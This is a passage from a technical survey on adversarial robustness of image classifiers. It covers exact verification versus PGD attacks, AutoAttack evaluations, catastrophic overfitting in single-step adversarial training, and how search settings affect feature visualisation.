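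The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program, which is much easier to solve, but it also allows outputs that the real network could never produce. With l = −1 and h = 2, a unit with input 0 could have any output up to 2/3, although its real output is 0. If no wrong class can overtake the true one even then, the image has a certificate. Otherwise the solver picks a unit and splits the problem into two, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1. It keeps splitting until it finds a real adversarial example or rules out every branch. The result does not depend on a starting point or step size.

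Splitting on every unit would be infeasible for most networks, so Tjeng and colleagues first calculate bounds on each unit's input. A unit whose input is never negative passes it on unchanged, and one whose input is never positive always outputs 0, so neither needs a variable a. They call the remaining units unstable. They also drop any wrong class whose highest possible logit is below the lowest possible logit of another class.

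These steps remove most of the work on some networks. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units, an average of only 121 were unstable per image at ε = 0.1 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1). More than 95% of images needed no splitting. The search took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, or about ten hours for the 10,000-image test set.

### How many adversarial examples PGD missed

For five combinations of network and ε, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each MNIST test image had an adversarial example, which gives the true robust accuracy. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how often PGD failed to find an adversarial example for a correctly classified image that had one. "Certified training" means minimising a provable upper bound on the worst loss in the box. Each of the four networks with certified training was trained for the ε in its row.

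| Network | ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

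The exact search found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, and for some on which it had failed. In the first row, PGD missed only 27 of 10,000 images, so its estimate of robust accuracy was close. It was much less reliable at finding vulnerable images, because those 27 were among only 249 correctly classified images that were vulnerable. At ε = 0.4, it missed 976 of 2,285. Tjeng and colleagues do not give the number of steps or restarts they used for PGD, so a stronger search might have closed part of the gap.

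They also examined which images PGD missed when run from a single random start. For each vulnerable image, they calculated the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is the smallest ε at which one exists. PGD nearly always succeeded when this distance was small, and its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the test's ε. They had expected this, because a run succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example. When the nearest one is barely within the test's ε, adversarial examples tend to occupy a small part of the box, and their basins are probably small too.

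At the same distance, PGD did worse on networks trained for a larger ε, so distance was not the whole explanation. Tjeng and colleagues also point out that someone could make a network look robust to PGD by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the limit.

### Where exact search stops scaling

The time exact search takes depends mainly on the number of unstable units and of wrong classes left to check, not on the size of the network. An adversarially trained network with the same 4,804-unit design had 546 unstable units on average, and the search took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5. The search did not settle every image within the 20-minute limit per image, so the true robust accuracy is between 92.79% and 95.79%. PGD gave 95.90%, which means it missed between about 3% and 43% of the vulnerable images.

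A network with only 500 units was even harder to check. On average, 298 of them were unstable, and the bounds never ruled out a wrong class. The search ran out of time on 16% of images, so the true robust accuracy is known only to lie between 69.19% and 85.64%. The search failed to finish on only 0.31% of images for a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, which certified training had made easy to check. That network classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly.

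These results do not show how often PGD fails on large, accurate, adversarially trained networks. Most of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues settled completely had certified training, which may change the shape of the loss as well as making proofs easier. Later verifiers such as α,β-CROWN still split the problem into cases, but they replace most of the linear programs with bounds that take less computation and run on graphics processors. They can handle more unstable units, though each added unit can still double the number of cases.

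Verifiers can also be wrong, because they are complicated programs. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) checks them with planted counterexamples, which are inputs that a network has been trained to misclassify but that are hidden from ordinary gradient attacks. A verifier that certifies an allowed set containing one of these inputs must have a bug, and the benchmark exposed bugs in existing verifiers. The paper also shows directly that trained networks, not only hand-built ones, can have adversarial examples that PGD fails to find.

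A proven lower bound on robust accuracy limits how large the measurement error can be, even when exact search is too slow. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network for which other researchers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their combined attacks lowered the measured accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies within the 0.64 points between those figures. The network's designers had reported 96.38%, which was at least 2.4 points too high. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy alone gave 95.32%, at least 1.3 points too high.

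### Six indicators of a failed attack

Without a certificate or an exact search, a tester can still check whether an attack shows signs of malfunction. Pintor and colleagues turned six such signs into automatic tests:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it | Approximate the faulty component |
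| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average gradients over many random changes |
| Silent success | The attack returns a failure although an earlier iterate was adversarial | Return the best iterate |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss was still improving near the end | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
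| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

The first two concern the network and the loss, so a tester can check them on a few images before running the attack. For the second, Pintor and colleagues measure the loss at 100 random points very close to the input. The average relative change in loss was 0.06% for an adversarially trained network and 41% for one whose output jumps when the input changes slightly.

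Silent success detects the last-iterate error found in four software libraries. In a repeat of the original test of the network with the jumping output, this error made the attack discard an adversarial example it had already found on 23% of the images.

Incomplete optimisation is the rule, mentioned earlier, that compares a run's recent progress with its total progress. For an attack that minimises, let B(t) be the lowest loss in the first t steps of an n-step run. The indicator uses

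D = |B(n) − B(n − k)| / (max B − min B)

with k = 10 and a threshold of 0.01. For example, suppose the best loss falls from 2.00 to 0.50 over a run and was 0.53 ten steps before the end. Then D = 0.03/1.50 = 0.02, so the run needs more steps. A ten-step run gets D = 1 if its loss improved at all, because the last ten steps are the whole run. The indicator therefore flags every such run that made progress, including one that had already converged.

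Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences whose original tests had overestimated robustness. They repeated each original attack on 100 images, corrected the faults that the indicators had detected, and ran Auto-PGD for comparison:

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR loss | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
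| Keeping only the largest outputs of each layer | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Extra class for suspicious inputs | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Setting the step size automatically was enough against the ensemble, whose original test had used only ten steps. Against each of the other defences, it was not enough with at least one of the losses. Defensive distillation makes the network so confident that the gradient vanishes, and Auto-PGD failed completely against it with cross-entropy but worked with the DLR loss. Against the detector, cross-entropy worked and DLR failed. For JPEG compression, Auto-PGD with either loss attacked a model without the compression, and most of the inputs it found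 did not fool the full defence.

The indicators also flagged no problems in two sound tests, one of an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48%. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that passing all the indicators does not prove a result is correct, because they detect only known kinds of failure. The network with a planted adversarial example would pass all six if the original network did.

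A warning can also be hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six other published defences, and even with no limit on ε, the attack failed on at least two of ten images for each defence. They call all six evaluations unreliable but did not follow up with an attack that lowered the accuracies. The failures might come from regions far outside the allowed box, where the loss can behave differently.

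### AutoAttack's test of published defences

AutoAttack reduces the risk of a bad choice of settings by fixing them all in advance and combining different kinds of search. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also with nine target classes
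- Square Attack, the random search that uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as fooled if any of them succeeds. In 2020, Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 networks from 35 papers. On the 49 networks whose outputs were not random, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points on 13 networks and more than 30 points on eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than an attack that had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

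The combination matters because each attack can miss adversarial examples that another finds. On at least one network each, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy trailed the best single attack by 89 percentage points, Square Attack by 70 and FAB by 59. The targeted DLR version of Auto-PGD was the most reliable, never trailing by more than 12 points. Two attacks that give similar accuracies may also succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 network, the best single attack left 31.19% accuracy, and all four together left 29.35%.

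AutoAttack remains a common standard. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, uses it to test submissions, and researchers were still evaluating new defences with it in 2026. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test rather than a final one. Its fixed settings do not adapt to an unusual defence. According to Pintor and colleagues, it also returns the original image when it fails, which can make tests that reuse its outputs on another model unreliable. RobustBench flags a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack does better than the gradient-based attacks, because that suggests gradient masking.

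*AttackBench* ranks attacks instead of networks. Because the true smallest adversarial change is usually unknown, it takes the smallest change that any attack found for each image and scores each attack by how close it comes to these results. Only a few of the more than 100 implementations scored clearly better than the rest. Even when an attack gets a perfect score, there may be a smaller change that every attack missed.

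### When rankings survive

Many studies need only to know which of two networks is more robust. If a search overestimates A's robust accuracy by b_A and B's by b_B, then

measured gap = true gap + (b_A − b_B).

The ranking of the two networks is reliable if their errors are similar, even if both are large. It can be wrong when the search fails much more often on one network than on the other.

Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255. The rank correlation between the order in the original papers and the order under AutoAttack was 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order. The network with the highest published accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and into 17th place, and the runner-up fell from 66.9% to 26.93% and into 22nd place. Five networks account for most of the disagreement. Their papers reported accuracies between 57% and 69%, which AutoAttack reduced to between 26% and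 37%. Without these five, the rank correlation is 0.94, although the average accuracy of the others still fell by several points. This does not mean that published rankings are mostly sound, because nobody could have picked out the five from the published accuracies alone.

More restarts are less likely to change a ranking when the networks are similar in design and training. For example, *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* compares standard image transformers with versions that subtract one attention map from another. With three random starts per image, the version with subtraction was still more vulnerable to small perturbations. The size of the allowed set affected this comparison more. On Tiny ImageNet, in the paper's tests without restarts, PGD fooled the version with subtraction 28.2% of the time and the standard one 23.1%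 of the time at ε = 1/255. At 2/255 the rates were 38.7% and 38.6%, a gap too small to support a ranking under any settings. At 4/255 the order reversed, with rates of 63.2% and 64.9%.

Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast between restarts and steps on their pretrained image networks. They ranked 20 networks by median drift, their measure of what PGD gains over a single step, and the rankings with one restart and with five were nearly the same (correlation above 0.97). This result covers only drift, and rankings by robust accuracy could be less stable. The extra restarts did strengthen drift's rank correlation with the later drop in accuracy, which rose from 0.717 with one restart to 0.811 with five across all 42 networks.

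Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 200 changed the results far more than adding restarts did. Going on to 500 steps changed little, and the rankings of networks by accuracy lost since step 10 had a correlation of 0.996 between 200 and 500 steps. For these networks, a tester with limited time would therefore learn more from longer runs than from more restarts, at least up to 200 steps. Huang and colleagues also tested four networks with robust training, and none of them lost any accuracy between 10 and 200 steps. These networks had much larger margins relative to the small ε of the test, so a 10-step search was enough to separate them from their ordinary counterparts, but it could not have shown which of the four was the most robust at a larger ε.

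## How search settings shape adversarially trained models

In adversarial training, the network learns from images that the search produces, so the search's starting point, step size and number of steps affect the final weights. A weak search in a robustness test makes the robustness estimate wrong but doesn't change the network.

### The min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that make the worst-case loss small:

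minimise over θ: Σᵢ max ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with each maximum taken over all δ in the allowed set.

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label, δ is the change to the image, and ℓ is usually cross-entropy. For each batch of images, the training program runs N steps of PGD with the weights fixed, then updates the weights once on the altered images. This takes N gradient calculations for the inputs and one for the weights, compared with one in total for ordinary training.

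Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss for one image. To reduce φ, the program needs to know how it changes with θ, but the worst δ also changes with θ. Danskin's theorem shows that, to first order, the program can ignore this second effect. The theorem assumes that the allowed set is closed and bounded, and that ℓ has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with θ and δ. For any direction u in weight space,

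slope of φ along u = the largest value of u·∇ℓ(θ, δ*) over all maximisers δ*,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. If there is only one maximiser, the gradient of φ is simply the gradient of ℓ at that δ*.

ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem, but it still requires at least one exact maximiser, which PGD is not guaranteed to find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply to adversarial training, although the method works well in practice.

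A poor inner solution can stop training. Suppose the loss is ReLU(θx), the weight θ is 1, and x ranges from −1 to 1. The worst input is x = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is also 1, so the correct update lowers θ. If PGD starts at x = −0.5, the loss is flat there, so the search never moves. The gradient with respect to θ is also zero at that point, so the weight does not change.

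Mądry and colleagues offer a weaker justification for approximate searches. They apply the theorem to a smaller region where the input PGD found has the highest loss. A small enough weight update then reduces the loss at that input, but it may increase the loss elsewhere in the allowed set.

### When several inputs are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that training can use the gradient at any exact maximiser, as long as that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false, because the resulting update can increase the worst-case loss.

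*Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives an example in which a gradient step taken at a maximiser raises the worst-case loss. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update makes θ negative and φ rises. However, θ = 0 already minimises φ, so no update could have lowered it.

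With two weights, the program can miss an improvement. Suppose two inputs tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to the weights are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). If PGD finds only the first input, an update of (−0.1, 0) lowers that input's loss by 0.1 but raises the other's by 0.2. An update of (−0.1, −0.3) lowers both losses by 0.1. This update is the negative of the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, which gives 70% of the weight to the first and 30% to the second.

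Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction, finds several adversarial examples for each image and looks for the best weighted average of their gradients, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains.

This problem can occur even when the losses are not exactly equal. If the second input's loss starts 0.05 below the first's, the update of (−0.1, 0) still raises the worst-case loss by 0.15. Near-ties are probably common, since PGD runs from different starts often end at distant inputs with similar losses. Even so, Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary PGD training does better than their method on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling a network's internal values. They say current theory cannot explain this.

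### Training with a single step

The inner search takes most of the computation in adversarial training, so researchers have tried to reduce the search to one step. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with one gradient-sign step per image and ε = 8/255. They tested the networks against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Start of the training search | Step size | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
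|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Uniform random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Uniform random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Uniform random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Changing only the starting point raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%, but doubling the step size brought it back to zero. When Wong and colleagues varied the step size from 1/255 to 16/255, robustness improved as the step size increased to 10/255 and fell to zero above 11/255.

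Wong and colleagues describe single-step training with a random start as being as effective as PGD training. That is true if the comparison is with the 45.80% accuracy under attack that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but that figure was for a different network and a weaker attack. When Wong and colleagues gave seven-step PGD training the same modern speed-ups as single-step training, it reached 50.69%, but took 68.8 minutes rather than about 12.

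Single-step training can still produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues used exact search to check two small MNIST networks. At ε = 0.1, true robust accuracy was 96.8% with single-step training and 96.7% with PGD training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The runs that ended at 0% first became fairly robust, then lost this robustness within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

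Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone monitoring only the single-step attack would have thought the network had suddenly become much more robust.

Before the collapse, PGD never found an average loss more than 5% above the single-step loss, so one step solved the inner problem well. After the collapse, one step was no longer enough because the loss was no longer close to linear around each image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this linearity with gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the input gradients at an image and at a random point in its box. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

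Attacks with different step sizes show where a network's adversarial examples are. *SORA* reports that a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255 was far less accurate on images perturbed by a single step of 2/255 than on those perturbed by a single step of 6/255. The network had learned to classify the original images and the inputs that the training step reached, but not some of the inputs in between. PGD finds these inputs because it takes smaller steps.

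*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found a warning sign shortly before the collapse, when the training step already lowered the loss on a few images instead of raising it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure even in a small network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such filters in deep networks.

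### Why random starts help

Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit of random starts to more diverse training perturbations. A full step from the original image changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with ten PGD steps and then moving every perturbation to a corner of the box, where every pixel changes by ε. The resulting networks had 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training on inputs from inside the box is therefore unnecessary when the search is good.

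They proposed instead that random starts help by making the perturbation shorter, so that a linear approximation is more accurate. Suppose a pixel starts at a uniform random change η between −ε and ε, and the step moves it up by α. After clipping, its change is the smaller of η + α and ε. Averaging the square of this over η gives

mean squared change = ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

For ε = 8/255, the square root is about 7.1/255 when α = 10/255 and exactly 8/255 when α = 16/255. A full step from the original image also gives 8/255, and training collapsed with both of these settings, the full step and α = 16/255.

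If length is what matters, a shorter step from the original image should work without a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried a step of 7/255 and got 45.35% robust accuracy. They got 45.60% with a random start and a step of 10/255, and 36.35% with a full step from the original image. In all three cases, they stopped training early if a collapse began. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that training did not collapse with a step of 4/255 from the original image.

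Perturbation length alone cannot explain why training collapses. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) added uniform noise of up to 2ε to each image, then took a full step of ε and did not clip the result back to the ε-box around the image. If the noise and the step are roughly independent, the typical change to a pixel is about 12/255 for ε = 8/255. This is much larger than the change from a plain single step, yet training did not collapse.

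Noise and step size have to be in proportion. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε led to collapse. Larger steps without noise also failed. de Jorge and colleagues found that strong noise left the loss surface smooth, much as explicit penalties on non-linearity do. Shorter steps and stronger noise may therefore both work by keeping a single step accurate enough to solve the inner problem.

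Results on ImageNet show that the collapse can be unpredictable. At ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 20.6% robust accuracy without a random start and 0.1% with one. De Jorge and colleagues found the opposite, measuring 0.08% without a random start and 16.49% with one. The computation required had kept Andriushchenko and Flammarion from repeating their ImageNet runs with several random seeds.

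### Why training does not recover

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines why a network that was robust one epoch earlier does not return to that state. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches during plain single-step training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the collapse took only 75 batches.

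Pan also saved a running average of the weights, whose accuracy under PGD stayed at 44% to 46% throughout this period. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Because the training loss is nearly flat along this path, gradient descent does little to move the weights back.

This fits the earlier findings about the inner search. The training loss uses inputs from the single-step attack, so when that attack stops finding high-loss inputs, the training loss stays low even though the worst-case loss has risen. The best current explanation is therefore that the weights drift to a region where the single-step search fails, and the training loss does not correct the drift. The cause of the drift is less clear, and Pan describes the theoretical argument as informal. *Identifying and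 Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) adds that a collapsed network almost completely loses the features it had used for several classes at once, but this could be a result of the drift rather than its cause.

### Preventing the collapse

The simplest remedy is to check the network with a short PGD attack during training and stop when its accuracy suddenly drops. When Wong and colleagues trained with a full step from the original image, stopping early gave 38.86% robust accuracy instead of zero. But it ended training before the network had learned the task well, and accuracy on unaltered images was 71.14% instead of 85.18%.

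The attack used to check for collapse must be strong enough to detect it. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy against three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although a ten-step attack defeated the network. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, less than the ε of 8/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse even at ε = 16/255, where single-step training with a random start ended at 0% robust accuracy. The penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, so training takes about three times as long as plain single-step training.

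De Jorge and colleagues' noise method matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness with about a third of the computation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned logits instead of gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then found they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise. The noise method still needs some tuning. On a larger network at ε = 16/255, de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise to 4ε.

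Newer methods add little computation to a single step:

- *SORA* compares the input gradient before the step with the gradient after it, which the weight update almost provides already. In one run, their cosine similarity began to fall about 50 batches before PGD accuracy visibly separated from single-step accuracy. The method uses the curvature-based step size described earlier as an upper limit and draws a random step below it for each pixel.
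- *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm that shapes the step, at 1.02 times the cost of plain single-step training. With a noisy start and a further penalty, it reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.
- Pan resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value.

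Pan's reset depends heavily on timing. On one training run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. The reset also cannot rescue plain single-step training, because the running average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore combined it with a training loss that penalises differences between the logits for an image and its altered version. Two of four such runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, although Pan calculates that seeing no collapses in four runs is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

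### What more inner steps buy

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared several inner searches on CIFAR-10, with five training runs for each. They tested the networks with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts, at the same ε as in training.

| Inner search during training | Gradient calculations per weight update | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 2 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
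| One step from a random start | 2 | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| Two steps | 3 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten steps | 11 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At ε = 8/255, training with ten steps instead of two adds only 1.6 points and takes almost four times as many gradient calculations. At 16/255, it adds 23 points, because two-step training can also collapse. The two-step results at 16/255 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. One-step training with GradAlign gave 47.58% at 8/255 and 28.88% at 16/255, so it avoids the collapse but does not fully replace a longer search.

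The benefit of extra steps also depends on the data. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, models trained with ten steps at ε = 8/255 were 4.8 points more robust than models trained with two. The gains may be small beyond ten steps, since Wang and colleagues found little difference between 10 and 40 steps on CIFAR-10.

When adversarial training uses only two search steps, the right step size depends on the starting point. Two steps of ε/2 from the original image gave 48.43% robust accuracy, but the same steps from a random start gave 45.06%. These steps together are too short to cross the box of allowed perturbations, and doubling the step size to ε raised robust accuracy with random starts to 48.07%.

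Other parts of training can matter more than the inner search. In the benchmark that Pan used, averaging the weights raised the AutoAttack accuracy of multi-step training on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49%. Pan's single-step method, which also uses averaged weights for its resets, reached 50.45% in 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for multi-step training. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, compared with 26.90% for multi-step training with averaging.

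## Visualising and recovering inputs

When researchers search for an image that shows what part of a network responds to, or reconstruct an image from incomplete measurements, the image they find is the result. Two runs that reach the same objective value can therefore lead to different conclusions if they return different images. In a robustness test, it matters little which adversarial example the search returns, because any of them shows that the network is not robust.

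Most of these searches are not strictly PGD, because they add a penalty to the objective or change the variables being optimised instead of projecting each iterate back onto an allowed set. They still follow gradients over a non-convex objective, so the starting point, step size and number of steps matter for the same reasons.

### Visualising what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation looks for an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a trained network, such as one unit or the logit of one class. The simplest constraint limits the image's Euclidean norm. If the activation were a linear function w·x, the best image of norm ρ would be ρw/‖w‖ from any starting point. In a deep network, the activation has many peaks, and a norm limit does not rule out unnatural images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that a search without further constraints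 produces noise and high-frequency patterns related to adversarial examples, even with a carefully tuned step size. They describe three kinds of remedy:

- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also suppresses real edges.
- Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale before each step favour images that activate the unit in all these versions.
- Learned priors use a model of natural images to keep the result realistic, but then it is hard to tell what came from the prior and what came from the network under study.

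Olah and colleagues also changed the variables being optimised. They described the image by its Fourier coefficients, which give the strength and position of waves of each frequency, and rescaled these coefficients so that all frequencies had equal energy. They then ran 2,560 steps of Adam with a step size of 0.05.

Changing the variables leaves the peaks where they are but can change their basins of attraction. In the two-peak example, suppose the search adjusts u, where x = √3·u. A gradient step of size α in u then moves x by 3α times the slope. From x = 1.8, a step size of 0.05 now acts like 0.15, and the run ends at the lower peak instead of the higher one. With Fourier coefficients, each frequency has its own such factor. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their images looked better because the search moved faster or because it reached different peaks. The runs had not converged,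 since they kept improving with more steps.

### Different facets from different starting points

A unit can respond to several kinds of image, called its facets. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used different starting points to show each facet separately. For each class, they grouped about 1,300 training images into ten clusters according to the network's internal responses. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started one search from each average. For the bell pepper class, the searches produced red, yellow and green peppers. For the movie theatre class, some showed rows of seats and others showed the outside of the building.

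The averages already contain colours and a rough layout, so a facet may partly reflect the starting image rather than the network. But the network clearly contributed too. The search often redrew the main object with different details, and when the target was the ostrich class, some starts made from pictures of other animals still led to ostriches. Starts from cut or stuffed peppers led to whole peppers, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest this may be because whole peppers have a larger basin of attraction. When they started from a blend of two training images of different facets, the search usually ended at one facet rather than a mixture.

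For many units in two of the hidden layers, searches that started from very different average images ended at nearly the same image. One unit produced a yellow dog whether the search started from an average of photocopier images or of truck images, even though varied photographs activated it. Similar results from different starts therefore do not prove that a unit has only one facet.

Olah and colleagues found a way to get different facets without choosing the starts. They optimise several images together and reward them for being different:

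Σ activation(xₐ) − λ Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), with the second sum over pairs of different images.

Here λ sets the weight of the diversity term. Each entry of the matrix Gₐ is the product of two channels' responses to image a, summed over all positions. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions, so Gₐ records which patterns occur together but not where. The cosine is high when two images contain similar combinations of patterns.

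For one unit, an ordinary search produced the top of a dog's head, with eyes. A search with a diversity term also produced images without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur texture, and dataset photographs broadly confirmed this. But the diversity term can also add unrelated details or make images differ in unnatural ways, so any facet found this way needs checking against dataset photographs. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) uses sets of varied images to measure which changes leave a unit's response the same.

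### Fixing the Fourier magnitudes

Penalties on high frequencies often fail on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) replaced the penalty with a fixed magnitude spectrum. They write each Fourier coefficient as r·exp(iφ), where the magnitude r gives a wave's strength and the phase φ gives its position. Their method, MACO, sets each r to its average over natural images and adjusts only the phases.

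This halves the number of variables and prevents high frequencies from dominating the image. It also changes how far a step moves the image, because changing a phase by a small angle Δ moves a coefficient of magnitude r by about rΔ. The same phase change therefore has a larger effect at low frequencies, where natural images have larger magnitudes. No projection is necessary, because every choice of phases gives an image with the required spectrum. The set of such images is not convex, because shifting every phase by half a turn gives the negative of an image, and the average of the two is a blank image without the required spectrum.

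Fel and colleagues ran their method, MACO, for 256 steps with random crops and added noise. Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of MACO's images for one network, ResNetV2, compared with 20% to 64% for Olah and colleagues' method. The two methods used different random transformations, so MACO's fixed spectrum may not explain the whole difference.

On another network, MACO reached an average logit of 5.05 with crops and noise and 11.7 without them. Removing them also raised the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of distance from natural images, from 208 to 324.5, so choosing the settings with the highest objective would have produced the least natural images. MACO's constraint also prevents it from showing patterns that natural spectra do not contain, though a network may respond to them.

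### Repeated runs and the reliability of visualisations

Runs with the same starting point and settings can still produce different images. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports this for six visualisation runs per class, all started from the same noise image with the same settings and random seeds. Rounding differences on graphics processors can cause this. Near the valley bottom in the two-peak example, the gap between two runs grows by about 20% per step, so a difference of 10⁻⁷ reaches 0.1 in fewer than 80 steps.

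In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) measured variation between starts. Using a network that predicts brain activity from video, they searched for still images that would activate each of seven brain regions, with five random starts per region and 3,000 steps per run. Runs for the same region produced the same general type of image, but its geometry varied. All five runs for a motion-sensitive region produced streaks, and the runs for a face-sensitive region produced facial features in different arrangements. The evidence for the face region is weaker than it looks because Bladon and Bent replaced one of that region's five images with the clearest face their method had produced.

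The image with the highest predicted activation was not clearly the most face-like. The best face-region image reached 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent recommend inspecting several runs instead of just taking the one with the highest activation. That makes the images easier to interpret, but a researcher who expects a face may choose the run that looks most like one.

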